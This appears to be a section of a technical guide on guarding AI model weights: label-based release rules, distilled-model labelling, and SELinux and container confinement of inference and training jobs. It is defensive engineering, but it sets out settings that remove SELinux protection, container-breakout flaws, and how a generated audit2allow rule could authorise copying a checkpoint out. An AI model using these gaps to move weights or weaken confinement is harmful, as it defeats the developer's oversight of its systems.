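### Labels with several owners

In the military scheme, a central authority decides on releases. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, let each owner of data set a separate policy instead. A label lists the owners and, for each one, the people that owner allows to read the data. A merged checkpoint might have the label

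{Alder team: Ana, Ben; Birch team: Ben, Chen}.

Only Ben can read the file, because a reader needs permission from every owner. When a program combines data, the result keeps all the policies of its sources. The Alder team can add readers to its own policy or remove it, but cannot change Birch's. If the Alder team removed its policy, Ben and Chen could read the file, but Ana could not.

The exact rule is that a program may change label L₁ to L₂ if

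L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A.

Here ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than" and ⊔ is the join. L_A contains, for each owner whose authority the program has, a policy that allows no readers. Joining L_A to L₂ makes up for any weakening of those owners' policies, so the test fails only if the program has weakened another owner's policy.

Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, give the example of Bob, who sends his tax data to a program that uses a tax firm's private database. The finished form depends on both, so it starts with both Bob's policy and the firm's. The firm's program then removes the firm's policy, which lets Bob read the form. An inference server does much the same when it sends a customer an answer that depends on the customer's prompt and the developer's weights. A model fine-tuned on a customer's data should also have both the customer and the developer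 as owners, so that neither can release it alone.

Shared ownership can block a file's release if an owner refuses to answer or leaves the company. Myers and Liskov's scheme allows one party to act for another, so a developer can assign each policy to a role and name a deputy. However, anyone who can act for both the Alder and Birch teams can release the merged model without anyone else's approval, so an assessor should list those people.

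### A release procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to share the merged model's test scores on an Internal page. The release could work as follows:

1. **Request.** The researcher names the file, its destination and the reason for sharing it. The scheduler adds the file's current label and a list of everything the job read.
2. **Size limit.** The release program allows 20 scores of four digits per model per day, counted across all researchers. Scores from the merged model count against both Alder and Birch.
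3. **Format check.** The program reads the scores into a fixed template and writes a new file, so that nothing else in the original gets through. For a plot, it takes only the plotted numbers and draws the picture again.
4. **Named approver.** The owners of Alder and Birch, or their deputies, examine the new file. Neither may be the person who asked. The program then releases exactly the file they saw, which it identifies by a cryptographic fingerprint.
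5. **Record.** The program stores the sources, both labels, the reason, the approvers, the date, the fingerprint and the running total of data released from each model.

The size limit makes it impractical to steal weights this way. Each day's twenty four-digit scores can hold at most 266 bits, or about 33 bytes, so a terabyte would take more than 80 million years. One day's scores could still hold an encryption key, so jobs, like agents, must have no access to keys. The format check is necessary because files can contain more than they display. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* gives the example of a Word document that still contains text its owner tried to delete. Rebuilding the file removes such hidden material, but it cannot detect a message encoded in the scores.

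People who must approve every score will soon stop reading them. For routine results, the owners could instead give a 90-day approval to a template and the reviewed program that fills it in. Activations, generated text and any new format would still need individual approval and their own size limits. Checkpoints are too large for any useful size limit, so moving one to a lower label should require a separate decision by senior staff. A reviewer outside the research team should also check a sample of the records. The Information Security Oversight Office aims to examine about 1% of an agency's derivatively classified documents, and a developer with far fewer releases can check a larger share.

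### Distilled models

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may contain none of the teacher's weights, and people disagree about whether it should inherit the teacher's label.

The argument for making a student model inherit its teacher's label is that the teacher's outputs can transfer much of its capability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its reasoning model R1. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 47.0% for a model of the student's size that DeepSeek trained directly by trial and error. Under the join rule, the student's label must also cover the teacher's, because the student depends on text produced with the teacher's weights.

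The transfer can also be shallow. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. DeepSeek used students that were already strong and a large set of reasoning examples, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Developers can't reliably infer what a student can do from its origin, so they have to test it.

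The practical objection to inheritance is label creep. Public web pages now contain many answers from commercial models, so a strict rule would put other models' categories on almost any model trained on the web. The rule would also protect little, because outsiders can train on the same pages.

A reasonable compromise is to label the student according to what it learned from. It should inherit the teacher's categories, until the teacher's owner agrees to remove them, unless it used only text that any customer could have obtained. Training on the teacher's token probabilities, activations or unreleased text would therefore require inheritance. In either case the student is a new checkpoint, so it starts at the Weights level with a category of its own. A student that inherits categories can still be published if the teacher's owner approves. For example, Google trained two of its Gemma 2 models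 on a larger model's token probabilities and published their weights in 2024. Under this compromise, the larger model's owner would have had to approve their publication.

Large collections of answers need more protection than single ones. A developer may send each answer to a customer but should label a file of a million answers Confidential, because it is a ready-made training set. If DeepSeek's examples averaged ten kilobytes each, the whole set would be eight gigabytes, less than 1% of a terabyte checkpoint. A limit on outgoing data designed to stop the theft of weights could easily let it through.

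Checking the content of released text would not solve the problem either. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no visible connection to owls. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model, so it is a bigger concern when a developer trains its own models on the text than when a competitor does.

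If someone trains a model on released text outside the developer's systems, the developer's labels cannot follow the capability into the new model. Its weights are different numbers in a different file, on a machine that does not enforce the developer's rules. The developer can only act earlier, by withholding token probabilities and hidden reasoning, limiting how much each customer can collect, and watching for groups of accounts that appear to be building a training set.

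## Confining jobs that read weights with SELinux

Labels and release rules have no effect unless an operating system enforces them. On Linux the usual tool is SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux), which the US National Security Agency developed and Red Hat's distributions enable by default. An administrator writes a policy that lists what each kind of program may do, and the kernel blocks everything else. A strict policy can let an inference server read checkpoints and write only to the one socket it uses to answer prompts. The standard policy for containers is much looser. It prevents containers from accessing one another's files but does little to stop a container that can read weights from sending them over the network.

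### Where SELinux sits in Linux

*Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* (Loscocco and Smalley, 2001) presented SELinux as a prototype that added mandatory access control to an ordinary operating system. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, was willing to consider a general framework that could support any security model. Several projects built one together, and it joined the mainstream kernel in December 2003 (Smalley, Fraser and Vance, *Linux Security Modules*). The framework adds hooks, which are calls to a security module at critical points in the kernel's code, and fields where the module can keep labels for processes, files, sockets and network packets. SELinux is one such module, and AppArmor, Ubuntu's default, is another.

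When an inference server opens a checkpoint, the check works as follows:

1. The kernel checks the ordinary file permissions. If they forbid the access, the call fails and SELinux plays no part.
2. The kernel calls the hook for opening files, and SELinux looks up the labels of the process and the file.
3. SELinux searches a cache for a recent decision on the same labels. If it finds none, a component called the security server works out the answer from the policy.
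4. The kernel carries out the decision. A refusal returns an error to the program and normally leaves an entry in the audit log.

SELinux can only narrow what ordinary permissions allow. According to *The SELinux Notebook*, the security server decides whether to allow an access, and the code that manages the object must enforce that decision. The kernel does this for files and sockets. A storage service that keeps many checkpoints in one large file would have to query SELinux and enforce its decisions itself. Otherwise, the same SELinux rules would apply to every checkpoint in the file.

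When a program reads or writes an open file, SELinux rechecks its permission if a label or the policy has changed since the program opened the file. The recheck doesn't cover files the program has already mapped into memory, and many inference servers load weights this way. Anyone who makes a checkpoint's label more restrictive should also restart the jobs using it.

### The four parts of a context

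In SELinux, a label is called a context. Packt's *Labeling all resources and objects* gives the example of `system_u:system_r:sshd_t:s0-s0:c0.c1023`, the context of the program that accepts remote logins.

| Part | In the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| User | `system_u` | Limits which roles the process can take; separate from the Linux user name |
| Role | `system_r` | Limits which types the process can run under |
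| Type | `sshd_t` | Determines what the process can access |
| Range | `s0-s0:c0.c1023` | Gives a current level and a clearance, each with its categories |

In the earlier Bell–LaPadula notation, the low end of the range is the current level, cur(s), and the high end is the clearance, clear(s). Here the current level is s0 with no categories, and the clearance is s0 with all 1,024. The type matters most in practice. According to Packt, over 99% of policy rules deal only with pairs of types.

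### A policy for an inference server

Type enforcement allows an access only if a rule names the type of the process, the type of the object, the class of object (such as file or socket) and the permitted operations. SELinux grants no access by default. Pearson's textbook *SELinux by Example* notes that it therefore has no built-in superuser, so a process running as root needs rules like any other.

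This illustrative policy is for an inference server that exchanges prompts and answers with a separate gateway program on the same machine:

```
type infer_t;        # the inference server
type gateway_t;      # the gateway program
type weights_t;      # checkpoint files
type prompt_sock_t;  # the gateway's local socket

allow infer_t weights_t:dir search;
allow infer_t weights_t:file { open read getattr map };
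allow infer_t prompt_sock_t:sock_file write;
allow infer_t self:unix_stream_socket { create connect read write };
allow infer_t gateway_t:unix_stream_socket connectto;

neverallow infer_t ~infer_t:file { create write append };
neverallow infer_t *:blk_file { open write append };
neverallow infer_t *:{ tcp_socket udp_socket } create;
```

Only the `allow` lines take effect while the server runs. The `neverallow` lines make the policy compiler reject any later rule that would break them. The first `neverallow` line exempts objects of type `infer_t`, because Linux presents information about a running process as files with the process's own type. Some distributions skip the `neverallow` check when an administrator installs an extra policy module, so a developer should run it whenever the policy changes. A working server also needs rules for its libraries, start-up and accelerator.

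| Call by the server | What SELinux looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open a checkpoint for reading | `infer_t` may open and read `weights_t` files | Allowed |
| Connect to the gateway | `infer_t` may write to `prompt_sock_t` and connect to `gateway_t` | Allowed |
| Send an answer | `infer_t` may write to its own local socket | Allowed |
| Create a file in the temporary directory | No rule lets `infer_t` add files there | Refused |
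| Open a USB drive for writing | No rule covers `infer_t` and removable disks | Refused |
| Connect to an outside server | No rule lets `infer_t` create a TCP socket | Refused |

The three refusals hold even if an attacker has taken over the server or the server runs as root, provided the kernel is sound.

The gateway is still an exempt program in the Bell–LaPadula sense, and SELinux does not examine the text the gateway passes on. The policy does force the server's data to go through the gateway. The gateway needs no access to `weights_t` files, so a flaw in the gateway would not directly expose those files.

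A training job needs a similar policy with permission to create `weights_t` files. A new file normally takes the type of its directory, so checkpoints saved in a `weights_t` directory get the right label without the training code having to set it.

Three checks on the compiled policy will find most mistakes:

- **Readers of the weights.** The command `sesearch -A -t weights_t -c file -p read` lists every rule that lets a type read them. The assessor then has to ask where each of those types can write.
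- **Escapes to another type.** A process can change type when it starts a program, if the policy permits. The tool that Walsh, in *sepolicy-transition(8)*, documents lists the paths from one type to another, and there should be none from `infer_t` to an unconfined type.
- **Access to memory.** A debugger attached to the server could read the weights from memory, where the file's label no longer applies. openSUSE's *container_selinux(8)*, a manual page, describes a switch called `deny_ptrace` that blocks all such debugging and is off by default.

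### How containers and virtual machines get their categories

A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and networks but shares the host's kernel. Red Hat's *Why you should be using Multi-Category Security for your Linux containers* explains that almost every container runs as `container_t` and keeps its files as `container_file_t`. Type enforcement therefore protects the host from containers, but not containers from each other. Giving each container its own type would require matching file types, and the number of types would quickly become unmanageable.

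Container engines such as Podman instead use multi-category security (MCS), which gives all containers the same type but each one different categories. sVirt applies the same method to virtual machines. Each virtual machine runs on the host as a process of type `svirt_t`, and its disk image has the type `svirt_image_t` and the same categories as the process.

The categories run from c0 to c1023, as Oracle's *Extending SELinux Policies with Multi-Category Security* states, and the engine picks two at random. The number of possible pairs is

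1,024 × 1,023 ÷ 2 = 523,776.

No pair of categories dominates a different pair, because when two different sets are the same size, neither can contain the other. This holds even if the pairs share a category, as {c1, c2} and {c1, c3} do. In the following example, which uses openSUSE's categories, container A has {c1, c2} and container B has {c3, c4}. Both run as `container_t`, all the files are `container_file_t`, and the type rules permit every access.

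| Access | Category test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A reads or writes its own file {c1, c2} | {c1, c2} ⊇ {c1, c2} | Allowed |
| A reads or writes B's file {c3, c4} | {c1, c2} ⊇ {c3, c4} is false | Refused |
| B reads or writes A's file {c1, c2} | {c3, c4} ⊇ {c1, c2} is false | Refused |
| A writes to a shared file {} | {c1, c2} ⊇ {} | Allowed |
| B reads the shared file {} | {c3, c4} ⊇ {} | Allowed |

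Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster, groups them into pods. All containers in a pod get the same categories, according to KubeVirt, a project for running virtual machines on Kubernetes. A logging tool in the inference server's pod therefore passes the same category test as the server, and should go in another pod if it does not need the weights. Category pairs are unique only within one machine, so pods on different machines can have the same pair. Among about 850 pods with random pairs, there is an even chance that at least two match, which matters if their hosts share storage that preserves labels.

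Random categories have no meaning beyond keeping workloads apart, unlike the Alder and Birch categories in the earlier examples. A developer who wants both kinds can reserve some category numbers for models and set labels by hand. Red Hat's *sVirt Labeling* describes manual labeling for virtual machines. The developer must then prevent the engine from assigning the reserved numbers at random.

### Where multi-category security departs from Bell–LaPadula

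The last two rows of the container example copy data from A to B, which the star-property would have prevented at the first step. The cause is a single line in the reference policy, the common base for most SELinux policies. In Gentoo's copy, reading a file and writing to it both require

`( h1 dom h2 ) or ( t1 != mcs_constrained_type )`

Here `h1` is the high end of the process's range, `h2` is the high end of the file's, and `dom` means "dominates". The process must dominate the file for both reads and writes, so it may write to any file that has only some of the process's categories, or none. A similar rule lets it create such a file, if the type rules also permit this.

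| Rules | To read | To write |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula | cur(s) ≥ L(o) | L(o) ≥ cur(s) |
| SELinux multi-category | clear(s) ≥ L(o) | clear(s) ≥ L(o) |
| SELinux multilevel | cur(s) ≥ L(o) | cur(s) = L(o) |

The part of the constraint after `or` exempts every process type that the policy has not marked as `mcs_constrained_type`. The policy above does not mark `infer_t`, so if the developer put the category Alder on a checkpoint to keep Birch's server out, both servers could still read the file. Adding the mark to `infer_t` fixes this, and a test with the wrong category will confirm it.

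SELinux has a separate multilevel policy that follows Bell–LaPadula. CentOS's copy applies the stricter star-property, under which a process may write to a file only if their levels are equal, unless the policy exempts the process or the file. Exempt processes are the policy's trusted subjects. AlmaLinux's copy includes a standard macro, `mls_file_write_down`, that allows a type to write to files at lower levels, and an assessor can search the policy for it. Red Hat's *Using Multi-Level Security (MLS)* says that even someone logged in as root cannot read top-secret data.

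Few people use the multilevel policy. According to the description of Linux Mint's *selinux-policy-mls* package, it was written for a Red Hat certification and "will probably never be well supported in Debian". Red Hat's container engineers argue that it would also be less secure for containers, because containers handling similar data would share a label and a compromised one could attack the rest. This is a fair objection if labels contain only a level and a project, but it is weaker if each container also has its own category, which the multilevel policy permits. Their argument also concerns attacks between containers, while a developer protecting weights has to worry about data leaving the group of containers.

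For that purpose, the network is a bigger gap than shared files. In openSUSE's source code for the container policy, `container_t` can connect to every TCP port. SELinux therefore won't stop a default container that can read a checkpoint from sending it to any address the network allows. A developer should run weight-reading containers under a custom type with rules like those for `infer_t`. Red Hat's tool udica can generate a first draft from a container's configuration, but someone still has to remove permissions the job doesn't need.

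### Settings that remove the protection

Container engines make it easy to switch off labels for one workload, and people usually do this because SELinux blocked something the workload needed. The engine then runs the container as `spc_t` ("super privileged container"). openSUSE's source code makes `spc_t` an unconfined type, so SELinux lets it do nearly anything that ordinary permissions allow.

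| Setting | Effect | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged container | The container runs as `spc_t` and gains broad powers over the host | Forbid it on hosts that can read weights |
| Labels disabled for one container | The container runs as `spc_t` | Forbid the option in the cluster's admission rules |
| Labels disabled in the engine | All of its containers lose their separate labels | Turn label support on in Docker and containerd, which leave it off by default |
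| Shared volume label (`:z`) | The engine removes the categories from the volume's files, so any container given the volume passes the test | Use a private label (`:Z`) |
| Sharing the host's process list | Docker and Podman also stop applying labels to the container | Give the container its own process list |
| Unconfined logins and services | The type rules stop almost nothing | Give staff and services confined types |

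The last row describes access that can undo the whole `infer_t` policy. On Red Hat's systems, logged-in users normally run as `unconfined_t`. According to *Type Enforcement*, a process of that type can do anything ordinary Linux permissions allow. If the developer declares `weights_t` as a standard file type, unconfined processes can automatically read files with that label. An engineer's shell can then copy the checkpoint anywhere those permissions allow, even though the inference server on the same machine is tightly confined. Red Hat's *Using Multi-Category Security (MCS) for data confidentiality* notes that the default policy does not set up categories for users either.

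An assessor can run `ps -eZ`, which shows the context of every process, on a sample of production hosts and look for `spc_t` and unconfined types. A few of these processes will be legitimate. For example, the container engine's own type, `container_runtime_t`, is unconfined in openSUSE's policy because the engine has to set up every other container. The engine therefore belongs on the list of trusted programs, and the people who can give it commands must be trusted too. A type can also be in permissive mode, in which SELinux logs violations but does not block them.

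### Container flaws that SELinux did and did not contain

Most Linux containers start through runc, a program that Docker, Podman and Kubernetes use. It runs with high privileges on the host, so flaws in it can let a malicious container break out. Four serious flaws became public in 2024 and 2025, and SELinux helped against only some of them.

| Flaw | What went wrong | Did SELinux contain it? |
|---|---|---|
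| CVE-2024-21626 | runc left the container a way to reach the host's files | Largely |
| CVE-2025-31133 | A container could defeat the masking of sensitive kernel files | No |
| CVE-2025-52565 | A similar weakness affected the set-up of the container's console | Yes, unless an attacker also used the next flaw |
| CVE-2025-52881 | A container could redirect runc's own writes, including the one that applies its label | No |

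Red Hat's *RHSB-2024-001 Leaky Vessels* (2024) rates the first flaw as important because it could give an attacker access to the host. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-21626* lowers the rating to moderate for OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes product, where SELinux is always on and keeps container processes away from host content. Red Hat has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is sound. If a process escapes with the type `container_t`, no SELinux rule allows it to read the host's password file. But it could still read checkpoints that the host stores as `container_file_t` without categories, so weights need their own type here too.

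*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) explains why the results differed for the three later flaws. With CVE-2025-31133, runc gave the exposed file the container's label, so SELinux correctly allowed the container to use it. With CVE-2025-52565, the file kept its original label, so the default policy should have refused the write. CVE-2025-52881 was worse because it attacked the labelling step. In its simplest form, the flaw could let the container start without the right label. In its full form, runc performed the harmful write with its own privileges, and Sarai concluded that neither SELinux nor AppArmor could stop it.

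*runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, likewise calls SELinux and AppArmor "not a complete solution". The fixes are in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Sarai also recommends defending against the first two 2025 flaws with user namespaces, which make root inside a container an ordinary user on the host. For the third flaw, Sarai recommends running runc itself without root. All three attacks required a container with a custom mount configuration, so a host that runs only images the developer has built and reviewed is much less exposed. The SL5 draft standard's rule that only signed code may run in a weight enclave would reduce exposure in the same way.

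AI clusters have an additional weak point, because containers rely on host software to use accelerators. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that let a malicious image run code inside a privileged helper on the host. The helper runs outside the container, so the container's label does not confine it. A developer should patch the toolkit as urgently as runc. Running each sensitive job in its own virtual machine adds protection. An attacker who escapes the container is still inside a guest with a separate kernel, and must then defeat the virtual machine software and its sVirt label.

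### What happens to the label when a checkpoint moves

SELinux stores a file's context in an extended attribute, a small record that the file system keeps beside the file's contents. Copying the contents does not necessarily copy the record.

| Where the checkpoint goes | Label on arrival |
|---|---|
| Another directory on the same host, by ordinary copying | Usually the type of the new directory |
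| Another Linux host | Usually the default for the directory that receives it |
| A network file system (NFS) with default settings | `nfs_t`, like every other file there |
| NFS with labels turned on | The original label, if both machines support it |
| Object storage | None |

A program that can read `weights_t` files and create ordinary files can therefore make an unprotected copy without changing any label. The `infer_t` policy prevents this by denying the write. When a file is transferred between hosts, the receiving machine needs the same policy and a directory labelled `weights_t` to hold it. If its policy does not define `weights_t`, its kernel treats the file as unlabelled.

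NFS matters more for AI work because training clusters usually keep checkpoints on shared storage. On an NFS client, every file has the type `nfs_t` by default, whatever its label on the server, according to a note in Red Hat's bug tracker. openSUSE's manual page lists nine types besides `container_file_t` that a container can write to, including `nfs_t` and the types for Windows file shares and FUSE file systems, although Red Hat's container engineers write that `container_file_t` is the only one. Programs often use FUSE to make object storage look like a local disk. Files on such mounts normally have no categories, so two containers with different category pairs can both use a checkpoint there if both have access to the mount.

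The simplest remedy is to keep weights on a volume that holds nothing else. Red Hat's *Types* describes a mount option that lets root replace the default type, so an administrator can make every file on the volume appear as `weights_t`. Sharing one label is acceptable if each model has its own volume. Every host that mounts the volume has to use the option, because the server does not impose it.

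Labelled NFS is more precise but requires more of the cluster. Fields made it optional in the Linux kernel, reasoning that one client's labels might mean nothing to another with a different policy. The manual in CentOS's copy of the NFS tools warns that labels work only if all clients use a consistent policy. Commercial storage can support labels, and VAST Data's *NFSv4.2 Security Labels* gives instructions for the company's own clusters. Labelled NFS also lets clients set labels, so a compromised host with write access could change a checkpoint's label. A host without SELinux could ignore the label. The server should therefore accept connections only from hosts inside the weight enclave.

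Object storage services store a checkpoint as a name, bytes and optional tags. An upload tool can save the SELinux context as a tag, and a download tool can restore it, but the service does not compare it with anyone's clearance. The service uses account credentials and its own access policy to decide who may read the object. A developer should use a separate storage bucket for each label, allow only the enclave's machines to read it, and make the download tool write directly into a `weights_t` directory. Before relying on any of these routes, the developer can send a dummy checkpoint along each one and, wherever it lands on a Linux host, run `ls -Z` to see the file's context.

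## Keeping SELinux switched on

An SELinux policy protects weights only while the kernel enforces it, and an administrator with root access can usually turn enforcement off with one command. Many do so when SELinux blocks a job, and installation guides for cluster and storage software often recommend it. Android, the main counterexample, has required enforcement on phones since 2014, with a policy that specialists write and test before the phones are sold. A research cluster lacks most of the conditions that made this possible, but an inference server can meet them.

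### Enforcing, permissive and disabled modes

| Mode | Blocks forbidden accesses | Logs them | Labels new files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permissive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disabled | No | No | No |

Permissive mode is for testing a policy. Disabled mode is harder to undo because files created while it is in force have no labels, and Red Hat's *SELinux states and modes* strongly discourages it. The command `setenforce 0` makes a host permissive until it restarts. A lasting change requires editing a configuration file or the kernel's boot parameters, according to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes*.

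An administrator can also make a single process type permissive while the rest of the host stays in enforcing mode. The usual check, `getenforce`, still prints "Enforcing" on such a host, even if the permissive type is the inference server's own, but `semanage permissive -l` lists every permissive type. UCR Research Computing's *Comprehensive Guide to Warewulf HPC Cluster Deployment with Slurm and MUNGE Integration* makes the type `slurmd_t` permissive under the heading "Security Hardening". The program that starts jobs on each machine in a Slurm cluster runs as `slurmd_t`, and those jobs inherit the type unless the policy gives them another.

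### What an administrator sees when a job breaks

Corbet (2023), in *Disabling SELinux's runtime disable*, writes that many administrators have been turning SELinux off for almost as long as distributors have been turning it on, because getting it to allow a task is often not worth the trouble. When SELinux blocks a program, the program normally receives the same "permission denied" error that ordinary file permissions produce. One reader replied to the article that programs often log the error without naming the operation or the file, which makes it hard to tell whether SELinux was the cause.

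The explanation is in the system logs. *Various Selinux errors in journalctld on RHEL 10.1*, a post on the forum of the cluster portal Open OnDemand, includes a typical message. SELinux had stopped `sinfo`, which reports the state of a Slurm cluster, from opening Slurm's configuration file. The process had the type `ood_pun_t` and the file `var_spool_t`. The troubleshooting tool's output included advice to report a bug if the access was legitimate, and two commands to generate and install a rule allowing it.

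The tool labelled this advice "100. confidence", which means only that it had no suggestion more specific than this one. The generated rule would apply to every file with the type `var_spool_t`, not just the one `sinfo` needed. Open OnDemand's *Add SELinux* lists a switch, off by default, for working with Slurm. An administrator should try that switch first, then consider giving the file a narrower type, and write a new rule only if neither works.

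### A controlled comparison of three systems

*Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011) tested whether people could write working policies. The researchers recruited 46 people, mainly from information technology students, a Linux user group and a security association, and 39 finished. Each participant used SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM in random order. AppArmor identifies files by path instead of by label. With FBAC-LSM, which the researchers designed, the user chooses functions such as "Web Browser" or "Game" and the system fills in most of the detailed rules.

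Participants watched instruction videos and had about an hour with each system to confine two programs. One was the Opera web browser, which still had to browse, chat and download files. The other was a Tetris game that the researchers had turned into a simulated Trojan horse.

| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average usability score out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 70 |
| Participants who enforced a policy on Opera | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
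| Participants whose enforced policy let Opera run | 3 of 31 | 14 of 38 | 34 of 39 |
| Participants who enforced a policy on the game | 2 of 9 | 27 of 38 | 32 of 39 |
| Average time in minutes | 45 | 29 | 40 |

Three participants using SELinux and ten using AppArmor wrote a policy for Opera but never enforced it. The SELinux tool creates each policy in permissive mode, and the user has to edit a file to change that. Seven SELinux machines froze at start-up, apparently because of rules that participants had added.

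The Trojan horse results matter most for weights. AppArmor's tool watches a program run and asks the user to approve each thing it did. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, and some security professionals and Linux administrators noticed nothing suspicious. Of the 27 enforced AppArmor policies, 17 let the game read the system's password file and 15 let it connect to outside servers. (Schreuders and colleagues give higher percentages, which seem to include machines with no enforced policy.) With FBAC-LSM, only 2 of 32 enforced policies exposed the password file, but 16 allowed outgoing connections, perhaps because the tool had suggested "Network Game" as well as "Game". Even the easiest system therefore allowed, in half of its enforced policies, the outgoing connections that a thief would need to send weights out.

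The study has several limitations. The SELinux tools came from a 2009 version of Fedora, and a conflict with an existing policy spoiled 22 participants' SELinux results for the game. The researchers had also designed the system that performed best, although they did not tell participants. *An empirical study of three access control systems* (2013) also compared SELinux with a system its own researchers had built. Schreuders and colleagues concluded that SELinux suits policies that experts write and maintain. Their experiment did not test whether administrators leave such a policy switched on.

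### What installation guides recommend

The most common reason for relaxing SELinux is compatibility. Kubernetes' *Installing kubeadm*, written for version 1.36, tells administrators of Red Hat-based systems to set permissive mode, "effectively disabling it", so that containers can access the host's files, which some network plugins need, for example. Those who know how to configure SELinux may leave it on. Talos Linux, an operating system for Kubernetes hosts, starts in permissive mode because some network and storage plugins do not work with enforcement, according to Sidero Labs' *SELinux*. Penguin Solutions' *Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux)* describes a cluster manager that starts compute nodes in permissive mode until administrators have tested their applications.

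Other suppliers go further. OpenHPC's *Cluster Building Recipes* (2025) recommends disabling SELinux on the server that manages the cluster, because even permissive mode can cause problems. The automatic installer described in HPE's *SELinux Support* disables it, though administrators can turn it back on afterwards. Kunpeng's *Configuring SELinux*, part of a storage guide, instructs readers to set every node to permissive mode without giving a reason.

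Performance is another reason to turn SELinux off. BeeGFS, a file system for clusters, supports SELinux on the machines that use its storage but does not typically recommend it on the storage servers. Red Hat's *Disabling SELinux* accepts turning it off on performance-sensitive systems only where weaker security poses no significant risk, which rules out a server that stores frontier weights. A developer that follows BeeGFS's advice anyway should allow no user jobs and very few logins on the storage servers.

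Some suppliers have made it easier to keep SELinux on. Before version 2.8, the Lustre file system required administrators to disable it everywhere, according to Lustre Wiki's *Operating System Configuration Guidelines For Lustre*. Microsoft adjusts SELinux automatically for shared home directories in its CycleCloud clusters, although one setting can still make a whole cluster permissive. Weka's *Add SELinux support* provides a custom policy for its storage plugin that lets ordinary containers use files of type `wekafs_t`, the label Weka applies to everything on the mounted volumes. SELinux stays in enforcing mode, but it no longer separates one container's files from another's on that storage.

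Schreuders and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that SELinux policies are hard to write, because they observed people trying. The installation guides are good evidence of what suppliers advise but not of what administrators do, since some will ignore the advice and others will restore enforcement later. Corbet's remark and the forum complaints are weaker evidence still. They come from experienced people and fit the Military Message Experiment, in which the rules got in the way of routine work, but they aren't based on any counts. None of these sources measures how many production servers enforce SELinux, how long servers stay permissive after an installation, or how often a theft succeeded because someone had switched SELinux off.

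### Why Android could enforce it

Android introduced SELinux in stages. Version 4.3, in 2013, ran it in permissive mode, and version 4.4 enforced it for a few crucial system programs. Version 5.0, in 2014, enforced it for everything, with more than 60 process types, according to the Android Open Source Project.

The Android Open Source Project's *Security Features* forbids manufacturers from using permissive mode for the whole device or for any single process type, including types they add. Manufacturers may use permissive mode while first developing a policy, but the project's *Implement SELinux* warns that a device left that way fails the compatibility tests. The project's *Validate SELinux* advises manufacturers to try each new policy on a pool of test devices first. Since version 8.0, Android has separated the platform's policy from the device maker's, so the platform's developers and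 the device maker can each maintain their own part (the project's *Policy compatibility*).

Android's success is consistent with the usability study, because phone owners never write a policy. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to pass the tests, since Google licenses its own apps only for compatible devices.

| Condition | Android phone | Research cluster | Inference server |
|---|---|---|---|
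| Who writes the policy | Google and the device maker | Local administrators, if anyone | A platform team |
| How often the confined software changes | With each system release | Daily, as researchers write new code | With each reviewed release |
| Who can change the mode | Normally nobody after sale | Everyone with root access | A few operators |
| What happens if it is permissive | The device fails its tests | Usually nothing | The developer can refuse to deploy it |

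The last column depends on the developer running the server as a fixed product. If researchers can log in and install packages, the server has the same problems as the cluster.

The Android Open Source Project tells manufacturers customising an SELinux policy that it is better to allow too much than to break a device's functions. A developer protecting model weights can follow that advice for access to libraries and settings files, but not for permissions that let a program that reads the weights write files or open network connections.

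### Changes in defaults and off switches

Other distributions are following Red Hat in enforcing SELinux by default. In February 2025, new installations of openSUSE Tumbleweed switched from AppArmor to SELinux in enforcing mode, though users can still choose AppArmor, according to openSUSE's *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default* (2025). However, SUSE's 16.0 edition for SAP applications starts in permissive mode if the administrator installs the SAP packages, according to SUSE's *Understanding SELinux Basics*. Enforcing SELinux by default also doesn't protect a host if its installation script then runs `setenforce 0`.

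Kernel developers removed one way to disable SELinux in version 6.4, released in 2023. Until then, a program could disable it by writing to a special file during start-up, before the policy loaded. To support this, the kernel had to keep its list of security hooks writable, which gave attackers a target. Corbet explains that removing the option let developers make the list read-only after start-up.

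The change did not affect `setenforce`. An administrator can still add `selinux=0` to the kernel's start-up parameters or set the configuration file to "disabled". Fedora's *Remove support for SELinux runtime disable* describes how, with the second method, the kernel starts SELinux without a policy and applies no checks. A developer should therefore restrict who can edit start-up settings as tightly as who can edit the policy. The SELinux setting `secure_mode_policyload` blocks changes to the mode and policy until the next restart, which suits inference servers because their policy rarely changes.

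### How a generated rule can authorise a theft

HPE suggests defining rules by observing a cluster's regular operation, and the standard tools make this easy. The program `audit2allow` reads the log of denials and writes a rule to permit each denied access, whether or not it was legitimate.

Suppose a malicious package inside the inference server tries to copy a checkpoint to a shared network folder during a week of permissive testing. Permissive mode lets the copy succeed and logs it. At the end of the week, `audit2allow` includes this line among dozens of harmless ones:

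```
allow infer_t nfs_t:file { create open write };
```

If the administrator installs the whole list and turns on enforcement, SELinux will permit the same copy, as well as writes to any other `nfs_t` folder the server can reach. The log entry would look much the same if the server had been saving a harmless cache file, because SELinux records the types and the operation but not the contents.

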